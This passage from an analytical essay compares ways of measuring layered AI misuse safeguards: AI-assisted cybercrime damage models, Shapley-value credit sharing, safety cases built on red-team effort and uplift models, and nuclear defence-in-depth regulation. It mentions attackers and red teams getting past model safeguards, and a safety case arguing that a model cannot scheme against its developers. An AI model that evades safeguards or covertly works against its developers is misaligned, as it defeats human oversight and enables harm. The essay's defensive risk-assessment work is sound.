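Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands to avoid false precision. They accept a rough answer as long as it addresses the right question, which seems reasonable when the aim is to find the worst dangers. But assessors should judge a safeguard by the probabilities of the individual steps, which the framework already requires them to record, rather than by the risk level.

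### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues, a team based largely at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, went further towards actual numbers. They modelled how much economic damage criminals and hostile states would do with the help of AI. For each kind of attack, the calculation is:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

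Splitting the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes shows whether AI draws new people into crime or leads existing criminals to attack more often. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, which the team took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attacker may need to get into a network, gain higher privileges and move from one machine to another, and has to succeed at every step. The experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. Where an attacker has alternative ways to complete a step, the model uses an OR gate like the one in the chemical plant.

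The method has six stages. The team first combined possible attackers, targets and techniques into hundreds of candidate attacks, and chose nine to model, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to top state agencies stealing secrets. Next they built a model of each attack. They then used incident reports, case studies and expert review to estimate the damage each attack would do if attackers made no real use of AI. To check the review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

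In the fourth stage, the team used two benchmarks to measure AI abilities relevant to these attacks: Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the fifth stage, experts estimated how each part of the model would change as AI improved. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

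Nine human experts did this for one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small firms. That model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts.

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models, compared with no AI. Amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase. Expected damage fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which pulled down the averages, so part of the fall probably comes from the method. Estimated damage was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every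 task in both benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. In the one model that both human and simulated experts estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

### Where the safeguards would go

None of the nine risk models includes the AI company's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can use all of the AI's abilities, because people were still getting past the safeguards of leading AI models. They also leave out any improvement in the victims' defences. So the most detailed of these attempts to measure AI risk describes the harm that safeguards would have to reduce, but not how much any safeguard reduces it.

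They do suggest how to add safeguards, by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. This needs some care. Suppose that 50 gangs each make 20 attacks a year, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs the victim \$200,000. The yearly damage is \$20 million. With unrestricted AI, each gang makes 30 attacks and 15% succeed, which raises the damage to \$45 million. Now suppose that safeguards keep all but 40% of the gangs from getting unrestricted access. Multiplying \$45 million by 0.4 gives \$18 million, which is less than the gangs stole before they had any AI. The safeguard can remove only the extra damage, so the multiplication should apply to that part:

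$$\$20\text{ million} + 0.4 \times \$25\text{ million} = \$30\text{ million}$$

The safeguards therefore prevent \$15 million of damage a year. They would prevent less if the gangs they blocked could download another company's model that was nearly as good.

With this addition, a company could do something close to layer of protection analysis. Murray and colleagues propose translating an overall limit on risk into a limit for each modelled scenario, calculating the protection each one requires, and comparing that with the measured effect of existing safeguards. If the limit in the invented example were \$25 million, the company would need to cut the share of gangs with access from 40% to 20%.

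The models could also help decide where a safeguard should go. If attackers usually fail at one step, and AI is about to make that step easy, a safeguard that withholds help with it may be worth more than a general one. A qualitative list of dangers might point to the same step, but it would be harder to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage barely changes, its makers know the model needs fixing.

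Dividing the calculation finely gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer and reveal where they disagree. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed model will miss some routes to harm, which an expert judging the outcome as a whole might have allowed for without listing them. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the parts, so that the product of their estimates corresponds to no attack that could really happen. Someone who wants only the total may well do better to ask the experts for it directly. A total is not enough for judging safeguards, though, because it doesn't show which step a safeguard acts on or what would happen without it.

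The models also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, though easier crimes would presumably attract more criminals. This could make a safeguard look less effective than it is. If a safeguard halves the success rate, the formula halves the estimated damage, but the actual damage would fall by 60% if the lower success rate also led a fifth of the attackers to give up.

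### Sharing out the credit

Even a perfect model doesn't resolve the puzzle from the invented example in the first section, where safeguards A, B and C together stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts. Adding up the attempts each safeguard stops alone doesn't give 990, nor does adding up the extra attempts each stops when it comes after the other two.

Shapley values do. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share out the gains from cooperation. The idea is to add the safeguards one at a time, note how much each one contributes when it arrives, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average. For $n$ safeguards, the credit that goes to safeguard $i$ is:

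$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i) \right]$$

Here $v$ is the number of attempts that a given set of safeguards stops. Three safeguards have six possible orders.

| Order of adding | Stopped by A | Stopped by B | Stopped by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 900 | 50 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 900 | 10 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 450 | 500 | 40 |
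| B, C, A | 90 | 500 | 400 |
| C, A, B | 180 | 10 | 800 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 100 | 800 |
| Average | 435 | 195 | 360 |

Every row adds up to 990, so the averages also add up to 990. Safeguards that contribute equally get equal credit, and nobody has to decide which one came first.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values for a related purpose, to divide the increase in cyber damage among the factors in their formula. No factor was the main cause in all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. They worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor that doubles the damage therefore gets the same credit whatever order the factors are considered in, so there is no need to go through the different orders.

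The same trick works for safeguards. A cuts harm to a tenth, B to a half and C to a fifth, so on a logarithmic scale A gets 50% of the credit, B about 15% and C about 35%. In the table above, their shares are about 44%, 20% and 36%. Both divisions are correct, but the logarithmic one divides the hundredfold reduction in risk, while the one in the table divides the 990 attempts. Anyone who reports a Shapley value should therefore say which quantity it divides.

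A Shapley value is a reasonable way to explain where a system's protection comes from, or to share a bonus among the teams that built it, but it is a poor guide to whether to drop a safeguard. A's Shapley value is 435, but removing A would let only 90 more attempts through, raising the total from 10 to 100, because B and C would still be there. The decision depends on how many more attempts each safeguard stops when it is added last, which is 90 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C.

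The average is so much higher because A comes first in a third of the orders, where it is credited as if B and C did not exist. Safeguards do break down, and A is worth more when B and C are out of action, but they would have to break down very often to justify the average. If B and C were each out of action 5% of the time, independently, A would stop about 113 attempts a year that would otherwise get through, which is much closer to 90 than to 435.

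In this example the Shapley values at least put the safeguards in the right order, but they can also get the order wrong. Suppose that two filters catch exactly the same 800 attempts, and that a third safeguard catches 100 attempts which both filters miss. Each filter gets a credit of 400, and the third safeguard gets 100. The company could switch off one of the filters without letting any more attempts through, but a manager who cut the safeguard with the lowest Shapley value would let through another 100.

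The calculation is also hard to carry out because it requires the amount of harm under every combination of safeguards, eight for three safeguards and more than a million for twenty. No company will test that many, so the values have to come from a model. If the model assumes that the safeguards fail independently, its results won't show when two filters catch the same attempts.

Someone deciding which safeguard to drop should compare the expected harm with and without it while keeping everything else in place, then repeat the comparison before dropping another. Removing safeguard A alone lets through 90 more attempts, and removing safeguard B alone lets through 10 more. Removing both lets through 190 more, because either safeguard alone would have stopped the other 90.

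## The case for arguing the safety of the whole system

An analyst needs figures for all eight combinations of three safeguards to work out how much each one reduces risk, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about only the combination it intends to use. Some safety engineers therefore want developers to argue for the safety of the whole deployed system, with every safeguard in place, and to measure individual safeguards only where that argument depends on them.

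They would set out this justification in a structured, evidence-backed argument called a safety case. A safety case can include numbers, even a full probabilistic risk assessment, as well as things that nobody can sensibly quantify, such as how a company chose its testers.

The whole system also needs examining because it can be dangerous even when every part works. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes a risk assessment of an American missile defence system that found many ways to launch a missile by accident. Deployment and testing stopped for six months as a result. In many of these scenarios, all the components were doing what their designers intended, so measuring each component's failure rate would not have found them. Leveson is also probably the best-known critic of safety cases, so agreeing with her on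 this point doesn't settle whether a written argument is the right response.

### From reactors to oil platforms

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, and *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces the practice to the 1950s.

The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that detailed rules alone could not prevent another such disaster. Peter Wilkinson explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014) that this was because even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment, and because rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in technology. Wilkinson helped develop the British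 offshore regime and is defending it, but his explanation seems sound, and it fits AI at least as well as oil.

Under detailed rules, the regulator decides what makes a platform safe and the operator shows that it has complied. Under a safety case regime, the operator works out what could go wrong and argues that its precautions are good enough, and the regulator looks for faults in the argument. Cullen wanted both, and Britain kept some fixed rules. The standard an operator has to meet need not be a number, since British law has long required employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable".

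### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases got their present form in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue outside formal logic. They separated claims, evidence and arguments, which earlier safety documents had often mixed together. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a calculation, a record or an expert's judgement. An argument explains why the evidence is a good reason to believe the claim.

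For the chemical vessel in the previous section, the top claim might be that the vessel is acceptably safe to run at this plant. The engineers argue that they have found every way for the pressure to rise and dealt with each one. They then have to support smaller claims, such as that the relief valves are large enough for this reaction and that an operator will respond to the alarm in time. Calculations and tests support the claim about the valves, and drill records support the claim about the operator.

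Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Critics can use the tree to challenge a specific part of the argument. For example, the valve tests might have used clean valves when the real ones clog, which would be a fault in the evidence. Or the engineers might have overlooked a cause of high pressure, in which case the argument would fail even if all the evidence were correct.

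People are tempted to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that places test evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Most of the doubt lies in the step from "the model failed these tests" to "the model poses no risk", and readers have to guess how the writers would defend that step.

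*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments used in AI safety cases. One is the argument that layered safeguards collectively meet a safety criterion. A failure rate for each layer would help support this argument, as would a test of all the layers at once.

Some researchers also want to assign a probability to each claim and use these to calculate how much confidence the top-level claim deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) do this only for cases whose logic is already sound. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results, because its inventors usually offer only one example where the result looks plausible. Developers probably lose little by not assigning probabilities to their claims.

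### Evidence about people and procedures

Training, review boards and written procedures can count as evidence in a safety case, although they have no assigned probability of failure on demand and get no credit of their own in layer of protection analysis.

Suppose that a red team needs 200 hours to get past an AI system's safeguards. The figure means little if the testers were lazy or inexperienced. It means more if the company hired them for their skill, paid them well for each success and made sure that none of them owned its shares. These facts are reasons to believe that 200 hours is not a large overestimate, but they don't stop attackers, so it would make no sense to ask how often they fail.

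Process evidence can also support a claim about the future. A test shows how the safeguards performed last week, but the company has to argue that they will still be working in six months. It can cite its rules on who may switch off a filter, its record of following those rules, and the results of its drills.

Process evidence shows that people followed a procedure, but the procedure may have been the wrong one. Aviation partly addresses this problem through its certification standards. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* treats certification against a standard as a safety case with the argument left unwritten. Following the standard is good evidence of safety because the standard reflects a great deal of experience, although it may suit a particular aircraft badly. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, so they need to explain in writing why a review board,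 for example, makes a particular claim more likely to be true.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most fully worked example for layered AI safeguards. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant, without safeguards, would give real help to a novice trying to cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000 to spend.

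The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and filters both questions and answers. It also checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses, and updates its defences every 24 hours. Its main claim is that the assistant, with these safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a given class of risks above a stated limit, which could be measured in deaths per year or in money.

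The top claim rests on three others. The first is that the assistant could push the risk over the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The second is that the risk from this pathway will stay under the limit as long as the safeguards remain in place and the company follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only one pathway could push the risk over the limit | Experts' assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities |
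| The test requests represent what a real attacker would ask | Experts' assessment |
| The testers are at least as able and motivated as a novice attacker | How the company hires, pays and equips them |
| The company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies |
| The safeguards will remain in place | Its written commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

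The main measurement is how much effort the safeguards add for an attacker. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them from the protected assistant. The company records how long each tester spends and how many requests succeed. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer).

Most of the safeguards are not scored separately. Testers attack refusal training and the filters together, so if one trick defeats both, the measured effort needed to get past them will be low. This is a considerable advantage over multiplying failure rates, which requires assuming that the layers fail independently.

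The company tests account bans separately because a tester with no account can't look for weaknesses. In the main test, instead of banning testers, the company tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. Another team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. If a tester worked for 20 hours, would have lost three accounts, and needed 10 hours to replace each one, the total effort would be 50 hours.

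### From effort to expected harm

Fifty hours of effort might deter a teenager but not someone who has planned an attack for a year. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to convert effort into expected harm. Uplift is how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, which they express here as extra expected harm per year.

Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year and $D$ the average damage from a successful one. Attackers differ in how long they persist, and $f(t)$ describes how their total time $t$ is distributed. The chance of success after time $t$ is $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ if the company never releases the assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ if it releases it with them. The yearly risk without the assistant and with the protected assistant is then:

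$$R_{\text{none}} = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Each integral averages the chance of success over attackers of different persistence. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the formula for $R_{\text{none}}$. This appears to be a slip, because it defines $p_{\text{none}}$ for this case.

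The experts estimate $p_{\text{none}}$ and, with the help of capability tests, $p_{\text{pre}}$. The red team's results then turn $p_{\text{pre}}$ into $p_{\text{post}}$. Suppose that an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes a further $E(r)$ days, then:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

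The attacker gets the same help as before but has to spend longer to get it. In this model, the safeguards reduce harm because some attackers will run out of patience first.

### An example with ten attempts a year

Suppose people make 10 attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half lasting 150 days. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Success rate, brief attempts | Success rate, long attempts | Expected successes per year |
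|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 3% | 0.175 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.3 |

The last column comes from adding up the two kinds of attempt. With safeguards, for example:

$$5 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 0.05 = 0.3$$

The safeguards together prevent 0.3 successes a year, the difference between 0.6 and 0.3. The remaining uplift is 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125, or one extra success every eight years. If each success did \$1 billion of damage, the company would be adding \$125 million a year to expected damage. (With the misprinted formula, the uplift would come out at −0.3, as though releasing the assistant made the world safer.)

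The safeguards halve the total risk and remove about 71% of the risk the assistant would add without them. A company has an incentive to quote the larger figure. Whether the remaining risk of 0.125 is acceptable depends on the limit in the top claim, not on either reduction.

The success rates in the table match what we would expect if attackers had to spend one day on evasion for every day of useful work. Someone who persists for 150 days would then get only 75 days of useful work. With the unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 2% after 30 days and 10% after 150, so if it grows steadily, it is 5% after 75.

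With much stronger safeguards, the formula would put an attacker's chance of success below the 3% chance with no assistant at all. If every day of useful work required nine days of evasion, a long attempt would include only 15 useful days, and the formula would give it a 1% chance of success. Some attackers might waste their time like this, but a sensible one would give up on the assistant, so a cautious developer should not let $p_{\text{post}}$ fall below $p_{\text{none}}$.

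The example also shows a drawback of measuring only the whole system. If the company's limit were an uplift of 0.1 a year, it would know that it had exceeded the limit by 0.025, but not whether to improve the filters or the identity checks. To find out, it would need to test the system with one of them changed.

### What the uplift model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can choose figures that make each assumption conservative.

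Two of the assumptions are that a fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over the year and that each attempt is independent of the others. Two more are that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires. The last two are that attackers ask the protected assistant for the same things in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one, and that they aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more.

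The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed looks especially doubtful, as it did in the cybercrime models. If the assistant's release raised the number from 10 to 15, with the same mix of brief and long attempts, expected successes with safeguards would rise to 0.45. The uplift would be 0.275 instead of 0.125, even though the safeguards worked as well as before. A cautious developer could assume 15 attempts with the protected assistant and 10 without it.

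Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it more useful than no model. They also warn against too much caution, because a company that inflates every estimate will keep raising false alarms. The method works poorly for some dangers. If there are many routes to harm, it is hard to write a representative set of requests. If a handful of answers is enough to cause a disaster, the effort per request matters much less.

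### A month to respond

After the assistant is released, many more people look for weaknesses than any red team could include, and someone may publish a trick that defeats all the safeguards. The hypothetical company therefore keeps its red team working, lets it search for tricks that other people have found, and keeps updating the risk estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

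The one-month response time is arbitrary, but it can be tested with the uplift model. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working altogether. The risk did not jump at once, because attackers still needed time to use the help they were now getting. With the inputs the researchers chose, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

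In the invented example, a complete failure of the safeguards would eventually raise the uplift from 0.125 to 0.425. Suppose the rise is steady and takes 150 days. If the limit is 0.2, the company has about 38 days before the uplift reaches it, so the one-month rule is just fast enough. If the limit is 0.15, the company has less than two weeks, and the rule is too slow. No such rule would help much against a kind of harm that an attacker could bring about in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

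This part of the argument relies heavily on process evidence. The calculation shows how quickly the company needs to act, but evidence that it will act in time can come only from its policies, staff and past behaviour. A written promise to restrict access to a profitable product is rather weak evidence by itself. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release, and the results of those drills would be better evidence.

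### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Leveson's main objection to safety cases is psychological. Someone can always argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is, and people who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence that helps them. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems based on arguments for their safety, and that engineers should look for ways a system could become unsafe and design them out from the beginning.

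The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case that had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and that a good one would have prevented the accident. The people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the job as paperwork.

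Leveson's slides go too far in stating that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. In *Piper 25*, a speech on the website of the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave also blamed a long history of fuel leaks that no longer alarmed anyone, an ageing fleet, heavier use, budget cuts and reorganisation. His review criticised a bad safety case for wasting the best chance to find the danger. It recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, more focused and less dependent on outside contractors, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

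Defenders of safety cases need to do more than call for good ones. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers to search hard for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to record each one with its answer. This should help, although the people searching also want the argument to succeed.

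Wilkinson's answer is more convincing. The offshore regimes in Britain and Australia expect operators to be biased, so they employ well-paid regulators to challenge each safety case. Wilkinson thinks Leveson gives this too little attention. Other forms of approval suffer from bias too, since detailed rules also imply that whoever follows them will be safe. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list reports that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and safety case assessors, and sees no systematic difference in how the two groups approach it.

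Accident records do not settle the dispute either. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. Major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review covered perceived benefits, and Wilkinson conceded that there are few rigorous studies.

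Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They point out that hardly any safety activity has better evidence, and would rather ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. That is a fair question, but an AI developer still has little more than plausible reasons for choosing a safety case.

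### Risks that nobody has listed

Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technology, become less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. Safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and current methods for finding the dangers of AI are far from complete. Relying on safety cases could therefore create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe consequences.

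This problem could arise in the misuse example, where the red team, the uplift model and the one-month rule all concern a single pathway to harm. The claim that no other pathway matters depends on how experts interpret capability tests. If they have missed a pathway that matters, the top claim can be false even if everything else in the tree is correct.

Every other method in this field can also miss threats. A risk model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of, and a red team tries only the attacks its members think of. A safety case at least includes an explicit claim that its list of threats is complete, which a reviewer can challenge. But a safety case also concludes that the system is safe enough, while a risk model can be limited to an estimate for nine scenarios, with no claim about a tenth. The danger of false reassurance is therefore probably greater with a safety case.

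Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have made this worse by borrowing only part of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Many AI developers start theirs when the model is finished, and in effect argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they rely mainly on design decisions made years earlier. An AI developer could likewise start by asking what to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

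Their answer to Ryan Greenblatt is similar. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that safety cases encourage bad thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

Starting earlier would help with some unknown risks, since a model that never learned dangerous biology can't reveal it, even by a route nobody foresaw. But it would not help with dangers the designers never considered.

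### Which AI developers use safety cases

Ziosi and colleagues report that only a few developers had begun to use safety cases by February 2026, and only for partial or specific risks. They name Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Google DeepMind (2025) uses safety cases for models that reach its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model might pose severe risks. The company prepares safeguards and writes a safety case showing that they have reduced those risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the case, and general release goes ahead only if it approves. The company keeps updating the case after release.

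Anthropic's version is narrower and has changed. In early February 2026, Anthropic's policy still required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed a certain threshold in its ability to do AI research. The company had to identify the most important risks from such a model pursuing its own goals and explain what it had done about them. Later that month, a new version of the policy introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. The first Risk Report assesses several kinds of catastrophic risk, considering both the models' capabilities and their safeguards, and serves much of the same purpose as a safety case, though it isn't called one.

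Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias depended on a regulator with the expertise to find faults and the power to refuse permission. Google DeepMind's governance body can refuse permission, but it is part of the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of its Risk Reports. Outside reviewers can find things that insiders miss. In 2026 a group of them examined a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly working against its developers). They raised new concerns serious enough to affect which decisions the case could support. But Ziosi and colleagues note that in many supposedly external AI audits the developer has chosen the assessor, paid the bill and set the scope, and may have been able to veto publication of bad results, a degree of control that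 no North Sea operator could have over its regulator.

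## The case for combining required layers with risk estimates

A company that writes a safety case chooses its own safeguards and defends the choice. A regulator could instead require some layers regardless of the risk estimates and use the estimates to decide the rest. American nuclear regulators adopted roughly this approach after decades of argument over whether to rely on layers or calculations.

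### Structuralists and rationalists

By the 1990s, analysts could use PRA to show which parts of a nuclear plant mattered most for safety, and they found that some rules and equipment mattered very little. Regulators were slow to act on these findings. In May 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, sent the commission's chairman a letter titled *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. The committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" by people resisting changes that risk analysis supported. For example, such appeals had delayed new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and requirements for digital control systems.

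The committee did not want to abolish the layers, because it knew that risk analyses have gaps. It wanted regulators to show, in numbers where possible, why a layer is necessary and how much layering is enough.

Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers named the two sides of the dispute in a paper that accompanied the letter. A "structuralist" asks what happens if each barrier fails, adds something to cope with that failure, and then asks the same question about the addition. On this view, a plant needs a containment building and an evacuation plan, however unlikely they are to be used.

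A "rationalist" starts with limits on risk, uses PRA to check that the plant meets them, and then considers what the analysis may have got wrong or left out. Extra layers compensate for those doubts, so a plant needs more layers when the analysis is more uncertain. If the analysis were good enough, a rationalist could in principle license a reactor with no containment building.

American practice up to 1999 was structuralist. Sorensen and colleagues thought it had served safety well but had sometimes imposed needless burdens. It had also missed some significant accidents, such as a break where the high-pressure cooling system meets low-pressure pipes, which can let coolant escape outside the containment building. Engineers identified this accident only when they used PRA to study the plant as a whole.

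Structuralists can also ask their question about every new layer, so it has no natural stopping point. Rationalists do little better, because they have to decide how much layering makes up for a doubt they may be unable to measure. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that neither view reliably shows when there is enough defence in depth. Both ultimately depend on knowledgeable people discussing the risks and agreeing.

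Those people have not agreed closely. NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* lists nine statements from different sources about what makes defence in depth adequate. According to one, containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe accidents that damage the reactor core. In an example in the ACRS letter, however, a failure rate of 1 in 2 would meet a national safety goal. Drouin and colleagues also found that different writers had defined "defence in depth" to suit the document they were writing.

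### The 1999 compromise

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a structuralist approach to high-level safety goals and a rationalist approach to detailed engineering decisions. Regulators would set separate goals for preventing core damage and for containing radioactive material afterwards, so that no plant could rely on prevention alone. Engineers deciding on particular pumps, cables and inspections would add layers only to make up for weaknesses in the risk analysis.

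The four saw this as a practical, temporary arrangement. They expected the rationalist view to be the better foundation eventually, once PRA could account for most of what matters in an accident.

The ACRS letter shows how the top level might work. Suppose a plant suffers core damage once in 10,000 years on average, and containment then fails half the time. The plant must also average fewer than one large early release, which escapes before people nearby can evacuate or shelter, in 100,000 years. Containment would fail after core damage once in 20,000 years on average, so the figures are consistent only if no more than about a fifth of those failures lead to a large early release.

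The committee also wanted a third limit, on the uncertainty of the estimate, so a plant that met the first two could still fail the committee's test. In an invented example, two designs each have an estimated frequency of one large early release in 250,000 years. Analysts see a 1% chance that the first design's true frequency is above the limit, and an 8% chance for the second. If policymakers accept no more than a 5% chance, the second design needs a better containment building or some other way to lower the risk, even though its central estimate is the same.

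This gives the rationalist a stopping point, but somebody has to choose the 5%. The committee called that choice a policy decision, like choosing a safety goal. It also admitted that a PRA captures only some of the uncertainty, so regulators would have to set the limit low enough to allow for the rest.

To estimate how often a fire will destroy the cables of both a safety system and its backup, analysts multiply the rate of fires by the share that are large enough and the share that start where they could reach both sets of cables. These two shares are largely guesses, so the committee considered fixed rules suitable here, such as regular inspections of those locations. The fire analyses left out smoke, so regulators might require barriers against it. In such cases nobody can calculate how much protection is enough, and the regulator has to prescribe an amount.

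### Judging a change to a plant

The NRC had already put a version of the compromise into practice in 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which is for plant owners who want to change something their licence covers, such as how long a pump may be out of service. The current version, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five conditions for a change. The owner must comply with existing regulations or get an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, raise risk only slightly if at all, and monitor the results.

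The condition on risk is numerical and depends on how much the change would add to the yearly frequency of core damage and of large early releases.

| Region | Added core damage per year | Added large early releases per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it, normally without needing the plant's total risk |
| II | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if total core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early releases are below 1 in 100,000 |
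| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 in a million per year, and its owner wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs. If the longer outage adds 2 in a million, the request falls in region II. The new total of 42 in a million is below the limit of 100 in a million, so it passes this part of the test. The owner then repeats the comparison for large early releases.

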